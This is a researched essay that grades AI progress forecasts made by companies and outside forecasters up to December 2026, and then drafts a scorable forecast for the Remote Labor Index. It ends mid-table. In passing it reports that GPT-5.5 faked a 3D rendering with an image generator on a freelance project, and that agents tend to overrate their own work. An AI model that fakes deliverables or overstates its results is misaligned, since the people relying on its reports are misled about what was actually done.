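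### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025.

Whether the forecast came true depends on whose code Amodei meant. Fortune (2025) took it to mean 90% of all code produced, and on that reading it failed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, also concludes that the forecast had not come true, though it calls the situation somewhat complicated. By then, AI was probably writing more than half of the code that Anthropic staff added to the company's projects, and a larger share of their single-use scripts.

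The forecast did better, though later than predicted, if it is read as covering only Anthropic's own code. In spring 2026, the news site Hvylya reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its AI wrote up to 90% of its training code. "Up to" could mean that only the most automated team reached 90%, and training code is only part of what Anthropic writes. Even if 90% was typical, AI may not have reached that level by the previous September. The forecast was right about the direction but too early for code in general, and perhaps also for Anthropic's own.

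The twelve-month part of Amodei's forecast is nearly impossible to grade because he said only that it "may" happen. Fortune left out that word in a photo caption, which turned the possibility into a prediction that AI would be writing all code within a year. Forecasters who score executives' claims should always check the full quotation.

Even if the forecast had come true exactly, it would have revealed little about productivity. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of only 20–40% when AI was writing much of their code. Speed-ups can be this small because engineers also spend time on meetings, planning and checking, which take as long as before. If writing code takes a quarter of an engineer's week and AI does 90% of it without using any of the engineer's time, the engineer saves 22.5% of the week, which is a speed-up of about 30%.

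### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan and wrote in a blog post about them that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can work alone for days or weeks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

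Anthropic did not word the forecast consistently. Redwood Research points out that the blog post attributes it to an essay by Amodei, in which he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In the recommendations, Anthropic wrote that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and predicted that someone will build it during the current US administration, which ends in January 2029. These wordings could imply a probability anywhere from about 25% to well over 50% for early 2027, and Redwood assumed 50%.

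Redwood also turned the description into three abilities that people could check:

- AI can carry out all or virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- Within most companies or laboratories in most relevant scientific fields, AI can do virtually all the research that people could do remotely.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there may not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

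Under Redwood's rule, the forecast is clearly wrong if AI obviously has none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. The rule is generous to Anthropic because it counts the whole first half of the year as "early 2027". Companies could probably judge the first ability soonest, because they will try to automate their own research as quickly as they can.

### Redwood's doubts, and the position in December 2026

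Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6% chance. Its main reason was that METR's trend pointed to a horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026, on tasks that are easier for AI than typical work inside a company. It also expected a long tail of skills that AI would find hard to learn, and noted that a model can match a decent engineer well before it matches the best one. It estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, so faster engineering would not be enough either.

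Waiting until July 2027 to check the forecast would make it useless for planning, so Redwood worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic was right. It compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to end in March 2027.

| Date | Effective speed of research engineers | Company engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
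| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | No longer the limiting factor | Virtually all of them |

The task lengths are how long the tasks would take a skilled engineer who doesn't know the particular problem well. Anthropic never endorsed these milestones, so a missed milestone is evidence against Redwood's reconstruction as well as the forecast.

AI progress in 2026 beat the trend Redwood had used but fell far short of this timeline. METR's 40-hour time horizon in September was 2.5 times the level Redwood's trend gave for December. Redwood guessed that horizons on company tasks were half as long as METR's, which would be 20 hours, or two and a half working days. OpenAI's records suggest only about two hours of unaided work in October. Neither figure is close to many months. Anthropic's agents may be better than OpenAI's, but Anthropic said in November that Claude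 Mythos 5.2 had not met its threshold for automated research, a judgment it called uncertain.

Some of the description has come true. AI can prove unsolved theorems, one of Amodei's examples, and AI agents can operate ordinary software. The part about doing the work without people, which Redwood's first ability requires, has not come true, and Anthropic has published no evidence of it.

The forecast could still come true, but that looks unlikely. Redwood had decided in advance that if AI was on the fast timeline in June 2026, it would raise its probability to perhaps 15%. Evidence from company work suggests that AI was well behind that timeline, which supports a lower probability. Anthropic's expectation of further acceleration is a reason to keep it above zero.

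### Forecasts that were too cautious

Companies have also underestimated AI. In 2025, OpenAI projected that AI would make significant discoveries from 2028, but by autumn 2026 AI systems had proved long-standing open theorems in mathematics. This doesn't make the projection false, because OpenAI had not ruled out an earlier date. But anyone who took 2028 as OpenAI's central estimate would have expected such discoveries about two years too late, at least in mathematics.

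Amodei described a smaller surprise in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Amodei said progress over the previous three years had gone roughly as expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but was not sure of having foreseen the direction of progress in code, where models had advanced most. That margin is reasonable for a view of where AI is heading. But it would turn a forecast of early 2027 into a range from 2025 to 2029, and it is several times longer than the period the code forecast covered.

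ChatGPT and DeepSeek's V3, which Buck and Anders cite as surprises to company staff, are two more examples. Errors like these are rarely counted in anyone's track record. The public can see when a bold forecast misses its deadline, but an expectation that AI won't do something soon usually has no date and often isn't written down. A list of failed company forecasts will therefore make companies look more overconfident than they are.

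### The record so far

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Claim | Made | Resolution rule | Outcome | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final loss | Shortly after training began | Measured loss on OpenAI's code | Very accurate | OpenAI |
| GPT-4's pass rate on selected HumanEval problems | Before training ended | Measured pass rate in six groups | Accurate for most, too high for the easiest | OpenAI |
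| Research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | None at first, later tasks of "a few days" | Declared met on 6 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| AI researcher by March 2028 | October 2025 | None | Open | None named |
| AI writes 90% of code by June to September 2025 | March 2025 | None, and unclear whose code counts | Wrong for all code, probably late for Anthropic's | Redwood Research, for 2025 |
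| "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | Redwood's three abilities, by July 2027 | Open, unlikely | None agreed |
| Very small discoveries in 2026, significant ones from 2028 | 2025 | None | Too cautious for mathematics | None named |

The only clear successes are the predictions with a formula and a measured result, partly because they were easier. OpenAI already knew how large GPT-4 would be and how it would train the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also forecast different kinds of things, so the table can't show that OpenAI forecasts better.

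### Why companies have so little track record

None of the dated claims in the table included a probability, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated the companies are. Even with probabilities, one result would settle little. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving while the other gives it 6%. If it doesn't arrive, the reader's trust should shift to about 65:35 in favour of the second forecaster, who gave that outcome 94% against the first's 50%. If it does arrive, trust should shift to about 89:11 in favour of the first. Redwood makes the same point about its own assumption of 50%, since a calibrated forecaster would often be wrong at that level.

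Vague terms allow a company to claim success early. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that on 3 September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra likely marked the start of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Three days later, it announced a research intern that needs human direction. Both statements could be true if research is unusually hard work, but a forecaster who had bet on "AGI" arriving would have no clear way to settle the bet.

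The most useful forecasts may never become public. METR saw Anthropic's predictions for a future model, but Anthropic redacted them. At the livestream, Altman admitted that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before", but didn't say which ones. A company that reveals a prediction only after it succeeds can look accurate even if most of its predictions fail. Companies could fix this by publishing the scores they predicted for each model when they release it, including the wrong ones, and the date of each prediction. This would help competitors much less than publishing the predictions earlier, because the model would already be public.

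## How outside forecasts have turned out

Outsiders have forecast AI results with dates and probabilities far more often than companies have, so readers can score many of the outside forecasts. The oldest contest for such forecasts began in 2021.

### The early contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition math problems. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) both underestimated progress, and that the results were at the far high end of their predicted ranges. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were still furthest off, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, another platform, did best.

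In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* averages these probabilities with those given to the actual results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. Across the four, the average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

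Better language models caused all four surprises, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four forecasts wrong in the same direction. The errors are therefore weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent mistakes would be.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. So their low AI forecasts did not come from general doubt about new technology.

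On the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts but didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules, so this is only weak evidence for using a trend line to forecast AI.

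### The 2025 survey

By late 2024, forecasters had more benchmark history. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. The table compares their median forecasts with the results in Epoch AI's analysis.

| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
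|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

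On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the code that models start from, and 1 is the level human experts reached. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

AI Digest found most of the respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

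The respondents also had different information, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. That model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to about 72%. Two thirds of the respondents answered after the announcement, going by the leaderboard totals in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The overall FrontierMath forecast of 40% was accurate because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. Epoch AI found that the median was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

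### Why the survey missed

Among the benchmarks, Cybench had the least accurate forecasts. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated from existing scores and had just judged the tasks to be hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny, but the companies published them.

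Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep rising steeply until they neared the ceiling. Epoch AI thinks this expectation was reasonable and can't fully explain why scores fell short of it. Probably only 5–10% of the test's questions are faulty, and the models Epoch AI has run have together solved 87% of the problems, though no single model came close to that in 2025.

Measured in logits, the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified (7.1 points, or 0.55 logits) was almost the same size as the underestimate on OSWorld (12.6 points, or 0.57 logits), because each point corresponds to more logits near the ceiling. The Cybench error was larger, at 1.03 logits.

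The OSWorld error is harder to interpret. OSWorld's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so by December the test was different from the one respondents had made predictions about. Some respondents also expected models to struggle with reading the screen, but models can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface.

Forecasters missed by the most on revenue, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the three companies' combined figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Correcting the starting point removes roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio. The other half arose because forecasters didn't foresee that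 revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

### Ranges, risks and public concern

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. On revenue, only 58% did. The benchmark result is good, but everyone was predicting the same five numbers in the same year, so these hundreds of ranges are much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent predictions would be.

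Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. They put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. For the last category, many had doubted that models could meaningfully help people without expertise. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

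Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and the figure was about 0.6%.

The AI Futures Project suggests that because respondents were about right on benchmarks, their median date of 2030 for human-level machines may be about right too, though it calls this inference naive. Epoch AI's comparison gives a reason to doubt it, since people who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than people who expected them sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions also had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk. It seems people can forecast next year's scores well and still disagree widely about what those scores lead to.

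### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The panelists have been more cautious than AI Digest's respondents. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that nearly all of the panelists' forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

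Some of the panel's short-run forecasts proved too low almost at once. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on that post, however, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% was five correct answers, and the best earlier models had solved one each.

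In spring 2026, when METR's longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the panel's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos before the survey closed.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would take one doubling every seven months, which was METR's original trend. But the median expert did not expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030, which implies a doubling only about every two and a half to three years after 2026. These medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one person's view, but together they imply a sharp slowdown. Superforecasters had a median of 2028 for eight hours, so they were less cautious than the experts, unlike in 2022.

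The panel also expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved using AI in November 2026.

In the panel's spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the median year if that happens. This is a forecast about the panellists' future opinions as well as about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report over a question framed in this way, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

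### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third among 421 people in the AI Digest survey, which is evidence of skill but doesn't mean that her forecasts were close. According to her own review in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the true figure.

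In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March she had written in Planned Obsolescence that this was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and it had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

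METR later estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, a September model. That is well above the January median and at the 80th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result that high about one time in five, so the January range did better than Cotra's retraction suggests. The March guess can't be judged yet. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months after September, they would reach about 85 hours by the end of December.

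Unlike some other measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index was on track to finish the year close to its January forecast. Cotra expected the top score to reach 169. In August the AI Futures Project used 161 as the current level, with growth of 15 points a year, which leads to about 167 by the end of December. Someone who followed only the index would have seen little reason to revise the January forecasts, even though progress on time horizons made them look far too low.

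Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she assessed their status as of 13 August, with help from two AI models.

| Subject | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
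| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably possible | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

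If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten milestones should happen by the end of the year. Her overall impression in August was that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. It was arguable whether AI had reached the journal paper milestone. It had proved more than a dozen open results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper.

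The wedding is the clearest contrast because it requires months of dealing with vendors and guests, and Cotra expects weak judgment and reliability to hurt an agent badly there. She also points out that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work of similar difficulty.

### Schrittwieser's two trend lines

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser argued in a widely read post that people were failing to understand exponential progress in AI. He extrapolated public trends in METR's time horizons and GDPval results. He expected models to work alone for eight hours by mid-2026, and at least one model to match human experts across many industries by the end of that year.

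Schrittwieser's forecast is hard to classify as outside or inside. He works at Anthropic, according to the notes to the podcast episode *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, but anyone could have drawn the same trend lines. Outsiders can't tell whether private knowledge made him more willing to trust those lines.

PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that the best models at the starting point had horizons of a little over two hours. Reaching eight hours by mid-2026 required almost two doublings in under eleven months, or one every five to six months, which was somewhat faster than METR's long-run trend.

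Whether the forecast came true depends on the success rate used to measure the time horizon. At 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, months earlier than forecast. At 80%, the horizon published for Claude Mythos in May was only about three hours. The forecast was right by METR's main chart, which uses the 50% rate, but an employer would probably have judged it wrong, because a person who can be trusted with a day's work succeeds much more than half the time.

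Schrittwieser was right about GDPval, the test he extrapolated, though his forecast was too cautious. GPT-5.2 won more comparisons than it lost in December 2025, a year before the deadline, and scored well above what earlier results implied. But two months later, the best system completed only 4% of Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard. The two benchmarks support very different conclusions about whether AI now matches experts "across many industries."

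### AI 2027, graded by its authors

By the time *AI 2027* came out, its scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of those authors, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, though Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year. Others on the team had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. If so, there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower than the scenario, and slower progress would tell us little about the authors' calibration.

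Their first grading put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that benchmark scores and data-centre construction largely determined this average. On the measure closest to the scenario's main argument, how much AI speeds up AI research, the actual figure was only 17% of the predicted level. Company revenue was at 80%, and one of the scenario's authors replied that it had since overtaken the prediction.

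In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. Part of the increase may come from changes in method, since the team removed some older predictions and split the research speed-up into a public and an internal measure. The scenario's largest error was about public concern over AI. The scenario had also imagined that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and give computing power top priority, but the team saw no sign of either.

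### The revision of November 2026

The August update barely changed the team's own forecasts. Eli Lifland had earlier forecast a superhuman programmer in 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028. He thought 2030 now looked more accurate, and he again moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown problems.

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. Five days after that, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

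They read METR's findings as showing that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the version of their model with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. After that result, someone who had been 90% sure that the model was sound, and who thought a better one would have given the result a 30% chance, should be only about 55% sure.

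Lifland and colleagues used several methods to make their new forecast. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also took the old model's simulated futures and kept only those that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This filtering works well if the old model had the right structure and merely gave too little weight to fast futures, but it can mislead if the structure was wrong. The team reached no firm conclusion about why the model had failed.

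The measurement behind the revision is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. If the true figure is near 1.3, the August model was less wrong than it seemed and the November revision was too large. The forecast the team missed was about an estimate of the present, and it is too early to judge the team's forecasts about superhuman researchers.

### Long-range forecasts that change direction

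Other forecasters have also lengthened their timelines and then shortened them. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from Redwood, shortens the timeline again after several models in a row exceeded expectations. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) says its host recorded a video about why experts' timelines had grown longer, but the mood had already begun to reverse by the time the video came out.

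Forecasters are right to respond to evidence, but when forecasts of an event several years away move later and then sooner within a year, at least one of the changes was probably an overreaction to the latest few models. The FrontierMath forecasts after o3 show the same thing on a smaller scale. A forecaster can guard against this by checking how often the past year's evidence has supported a sooner date and how often a later one, and by changing the forecast less than the newest model seems to justify.

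Errors in a yearly rate also compound. Cotra's older "biological anchors" forecast used the computing power that transformative AI might need to estimate when it would arrive. An Astral Codex Ten retrospective on the forecast drew the lesson that "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." That parameter was the yearly improvement in algorithms, which the forecast put at about 30% when the true figure was nearer 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

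### Where the errors fall

One-year forecasts have a mixed record, so how far ahead a forecast looks doesn't fully explain its accuracy. AI Digest's respondents did well on benchmarks a year ahead, while the expert panel's forecasts for 2026 proved too low within weeks. AI Digest's respondents may have done better because they followed AI closely and expected fast progress. Or the years may have differed, with trends holding in 2025 and speeding up in 2026.

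AI Digest's survey for 2026 should help separate these explanations. It closed on 25 January and covers benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion at the end of the year. If its forecasts also turn out far too low, the year probably affected accuracy more than the choice of forecasters did.

The accuracy of outside forecasts has depended on the subject at least as much as on how far ahead they were made. Outsiders' forecasts have most often been too low on mathematics, programming, cybersecurity and revenue. The AI Digest survey, Cotra and *AI 2027* all overestimated public concern about AI. Part of that overestimate may be due to the measure. Polls ask people to name the country's single most important problem, so concern about AI can rise a great deal while people still name something else.

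Errors were large where forecasters had little history to extrapolate or chose not to use it. The revenue question came with one outdated figure, and some respondents ignored the Cybench trend. This explains the results better than the broader idea that forecasters underestimate the pace of technology and overestimate the pace of social change. Revenue depends on what customers do, yet it was the largest underestimate in the 2025 survey.

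The answers to some questions also depend on somebody's decision. OpenAI could remove a risk category, and OSWorld's developers could change its tasks. Conditional forecasts can be scored only if their conditions are met. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical results, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies deliberately slow down, a missed date will not count against the project's forecast.

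### Comparing outsiders with companies

On the evidence so far, outsiders have a better record than companies of making forecasts that can be checked. It is much harder to say that their forecasts have been more accurate, because both sides have forecast roughly the same thing in only a few cases.

| Subject | Company | Outsiders | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic expected it by late 2026 or early 2027 | Redwood Research gave about 6% | Open, unlikely |
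| Mathematics | OpenAI expected significant discoveries from 2028, in science generally | Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave 60% for a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | Came sooner than either suggested |
| Automated research | OpenAI aims for an AI researcher by March 2028 | Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman one in 2027 | Open |

In the first comparison, the outsiders look likely to be more accurate. In the second, both sides were too cautious. In the third, the outsiders expect a stronger system than the company does, and they expect it sooner. So only the first comparison fits the common picture of companies that exaggerate and outsiders who correct them.

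Even these comparisons are not quite fair. Outsiders mostly choose questions with a published score and a past trend, which are easier to predict than the arrival of an "AI researcher". OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss very accurately, but that was also an easy question of this kind. Companies also use public goals to motivate staff and attract investors, whereas survey answers need not serve either purpose. And companies have given too few probabilities to compare their calibration with that of outsiders.

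Both companies and outside forecasters can look more accurate than they were, because their successes are easier to see than their failures. Companies can publicise the predictions that came true and keep the rest private. Among outsiders, people remember the forecasters who finished near the top or wrote a widely shared post, and with 421 entrants some would have finished near the top by luck. People who never wrote a forecast down don't appear in the record. Public admissions of error are less common, but *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which criticised forecasts based on time horizons, was updated in 2026 with a note admitting that it had apparently been wrong.

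Outside forecasts are not always judged independently either. Lifland helped to write *AI 2027* and to grade it. He also decided how the questions in the AI Digest survey resolved, while appearing anonymously on its leaderboard. The *AI 2027* team publishes its grades and the reasons for them, so others can dispute them more easily than they can dispute OpenAI's assessment of its research intern.

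Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on questions that resolve in 6 to 24 months, giving more weight to forecasters who do well. Company staff could answer the same questions as everyone else, with their answers sealed until a model's release if necessary. This would directly test whether private evidence makes their forecasts more accurate. It would be less useful for deciding which side to trust on events a decade away, because forecasters' skill at short-run questions has so far had little connection with their views about the long run.

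## Writing a forecast that can be scored

The Remote Labor Index, the test built mostly from finished freelance projects, is a good subject for a full forecast because its scores still have room to rise, people judge the work, and 230 of the 240 projects are private. The forecast here is for its best score on 31 December 2027.

### The scores so far

| Published | Scores | Known set-up |
|---|---|---|
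| October 2025 | Manus 2.50%, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.08%, GPT-5 1.67%, ChatGPT agent 1.25%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.83% | One hour and $30 per project |
| After launch, before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 3.75%, Manus 1.6 Max 2.92%, Manus 1.5 2.50%, GPT-5.2 2.50% or 2.08% depending on the setting, Gemini 3 Pro 1.25% | More time and software, at least from Opus 4.5 on |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 4.17% | Anthropic's Claude Cowork |
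| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.33%, GPT-5.5 6.25% | Up to 24 hours, over 30 applications, a second agent as critic, $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% | Not stated |

Most of the scores up to July come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The November scores come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which cites Anthropic's comparisons.

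Scale Labs writes that its leaderboard uses only the 230 private projects, but the published scores fit a total of 240. Six and five successes out of 240 give the published 2.50% and 2.08%, whereas out of 230 they would give 2.61% and 2.17%. Every other score in the table also matches a whole number of successes out of 240, including Fable 5.2's 41.3% (99 projects).

Some of the rise from February to July may come from the better set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that agents tend to overrate their own work, so a critic agent now inspects each deliverable and sends it back for revision. The July results cover only three new models, so they don't show how much an old model would have gained from the same set-up.

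### A question that strangers would settle alike

The question could read, "What will be the highest automation rate on Scale Labs' Remote Labor Index leaderboard at the end of 31 December 2027, UTC?" The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Six rules go with the question.

1. Version: only scores on the present 240 projects count, and people must have done the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when people had passed 6.25%. In one of them, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and catching that requires opening the 3D model.

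2. Access: the model must have been on general sale at some time before the deadline. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. A Mythos score would not count. If a developer withdraws a model and brings it back changed, each release keeps its own score. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning model had a new safety filter and scored about ten points lower on a software engineering test.

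3. Tools: any tools, budget or number of agents that Scale Labs accepts.

4. Source: the Scale Labs leaderboard. A score published elsewhere counts only if Scale Labs' evaluators graded the work and the leaderboard is offline or out of date. Epoch AI's page on the index draws on the same leaderboards, but its description has placed current scores in the low single digits, so it is a poor substitute without a date on each result.

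5. Incomplete results: projects without a grade count as failures, and later corrections count if they appear by the deadline.

6. Changes: if Scale Labs replaces projects or alters the standard for passing, only scores on the original test count. If it grades no new model on that test after 30 June 2027, the question is void. Settling it by the last available score would reward low forecasts for a reason that has nothing to do with AI.

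Fable 5's score shows why the fifth rule is necessary. Import AI (2026) reported it as 16.1% in early July. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had graded only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, and the score would be 14.6% if it had failed all the others. By 23 July the leaderboard showed 15.8%, the score that three successes on the remaining 22 projects would give. Someone asked for the best score that month could therefore have defended any of the three figures. Under the rules, the answer is 14.6% until the other grades arrive and 15.8% afterwards.

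Any draft question is worth testing on a past date, with two people answering it separately. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work.

The chance that the question ends up void needs a separate forecast, and about 25% seems reasonable here. OpenAI stopped listing GDPval in its launch tables within a year, and APEX-Agents has already moved to version 1.1. The forecast below assumes that the question stays valid.

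### From 41% to a median

From February to 9 November, the best score rose from 4.17% to 41.3%, a gain of 2.78 logits in about nine months. The deadline is another 13.7 months away. The table projects the score forward from 41.3% at that speed, and at the speeds of five other benchmarks that have passed through similar scores. The last column uses the same speeds but assumes that no system can score above 90%.

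| Benchmark | Rise | Months | Logits per month | Index at end of 2027, no ceiling | With a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
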